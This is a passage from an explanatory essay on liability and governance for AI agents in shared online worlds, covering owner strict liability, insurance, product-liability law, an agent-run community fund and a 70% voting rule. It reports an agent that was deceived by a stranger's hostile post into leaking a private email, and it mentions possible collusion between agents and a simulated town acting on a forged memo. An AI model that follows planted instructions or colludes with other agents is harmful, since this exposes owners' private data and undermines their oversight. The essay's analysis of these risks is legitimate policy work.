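### Should owners pay even if they were careful?

Under negligence law, Tom would usually have to show that Dana failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, she would have to pay even if she had been careful. Moltbook's terms resemble strict liability, but only between the owner and Moltbook.

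Under strict liability, Tom would not have to prove what happened inside software he has never seen. Owners would also have a reason to limit their agents' access, since they benefit from the agents and choose what to connect to them.

The main objection is that owners can't foresee what their agents will do. An agent may behave differently among unfamiliar agents, and its model or the host's instructions may change suddenly. In Dana's case, a stranger also set out to deceive her agent. Supporters can reply that she didn't need to predict this particular post, because she could have foreseen that an agent with private emails might reveal one after reading hostile text, and could have given it an empty mailbox. This reply is convincing for leaks but much weaker for harms with no obvious connection to anything the owner allowed, such as a new form of collusion between agents.

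Making only owners liable also removes a reason for hosts to be careful. Suppose 1,000 owners each face a 2% yearly chance of a leak that does $2,000 of harm, or $40,000 of expected harm in total. Separate mailboxes cost $10 each and prevent three-quarters of the harm, so owners who must pay for leaks have good reason to use them. If they all do, expected harm falls to $10,000. The host could prevent another $5,000 of harm by spending $2,000 on screening. But if owners pay for all the harm, the host saves nothing by screening.

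Many owners couldn't pay for a serious harm, and insurance may not be available. The actuary James Li explains in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that thin records and unpredictable behaviour make the risk hard to price. If owners had to carry unlimited risk, cautious people might stay away, and the open world would have less variety and a larger share of owners with nothing to lose.

Tom may not find it easier to sue the companies. Frankfurt Kurnit describes product liability and negligence as increasingly central to cases about agents, but notes that product liability developed around physical goods. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it excludes free software developed outside a business and doesn't provide compensation for an invasion of privacy alone. In the UK, El Balad reports, the Law Commission has proposed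 including software in the definition of a product.

A reasonable compromise would make owners strictly liable, up to a fixed amount, for leaks and spending made possible by the permissions they gave their agents. For other harms, owners would pay only if they had been careless. The host would answer for its own instructions and for harm that continues after someone reports it. A shared fund could cover losses above the owner's limit. Some careful owners would still pay, but a known maximum is easier to accept or insure than responsibility for anything an agent might do.

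### The village fund

Some hosts also let agents make decisions for the group, as Agent Village did with its $10,000 community fund. Residents gave each of their AI personas, called Sims, a set of principles and a speaking style, and the Sims evaluated 35 proposals in ten rounds. According to Cosmos Institute, each Sim wrote down its reasoning and estimated how much value more money would add to a project. A program combined the estimates and allocated $1,000 per round.

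These estimates give more information than a yes-or-no vote. Suppose a Sim rates the first $300 for a sauna at 15 points, another $300 for the sauna at 6, and $300 for 3D-printer filament at 12. Although the sauna is the favourite, the best way to spend $600 is to give $300 to each project, which scores 27 points, compared with 21 for spending it all on the sauna. The real fund supported both kinds of project, along with a trauma-imaging study and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets.

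The owners did not confirm the final allocation before the system recorded it. One owner said their Sim had voted much as they would have, while another liked their Sim but corrected one of its votes. Two comments aren't enough to tell how faithfully 82 Sims represented their owners. A better test would have owners divide the money themselves before seeing their Sim's choice, then compare the two. Cosmos Institute hopes to compare decisions made by people, decisions made by agents and confirmed by people, and a mixture of both.

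It concludes that agents can't legitimately represent people unless a human is responsible and there are ways to correct a decision, withdraw, appeal and step aside because of a conflict of interest. The host of a similar fund could publish each allocation as provisional and give owners two days to change their Sim's estimates. But owners who get ten requests in a month might approve them without reading. Casper and Mindermann's companion report describes this "approval fatigue" as a weakness of human oversight. It would probably be better for owners to confirm the whole $10,000 once, carefully, than to give ten quick confirmations.

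Even perfect confirmation would not address Cosmos Institute's worry that people who leave decisions to agents will read fewer proposals, hear fewer opposing arguments and feel less responsible for the outcome.

### Emergence World's 70% rule

In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues let any agent at the town hall make a proposal, which needed 70% approval to pass. Proposals could change the rules, distribute resources, punish an agent or permanently delete one.

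The effect of a 70% threshold depends on who is present. With ten voters, seven must agree, but with three, any one agent can block a proposal because two votes are only 67%. Even a high threshold blocks few proposals when almost everyone agrees, as in the Claude town.

In an open world, the 70% approval threshold is also vulnerable to puppets, which are extra agents run by one person. If 50 of 100 agents support a proposal, a person can push approval above 70% by adding 67 puppets that vote for it. If all 100 support it, 43 puppets voting against it can block it. Giving each owner one vote would prevent this if the identity checks work.

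Agents may also vote based on false information. After the forged memo in Emergence World 2, the Gemini town voted unanimously to dissolve its bank. The vote harmed no one outside the town because the town and its credits were simulated. A similar vote about the village fund would have affected real people's projects.

Agents can safely decide matters that stay inside the world and the host can undo, such as street names, the order of the feed or taxes in play money. People should decide anything that spends real money, removes an owner, shares private data or weakens the safety limits. Expelling an agent is harder to classify. It is a move in a game when researchers own every agent, but in an open world a person may lose months of work. There, agents could impose a short suspension and a human could decide whether to make it permanent.

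The same division protects people who have no agent to vote on their behalf. If the forum's agents voted unanimously to keep Tom's email online as a historical record, the laboratory would still have to remove it.
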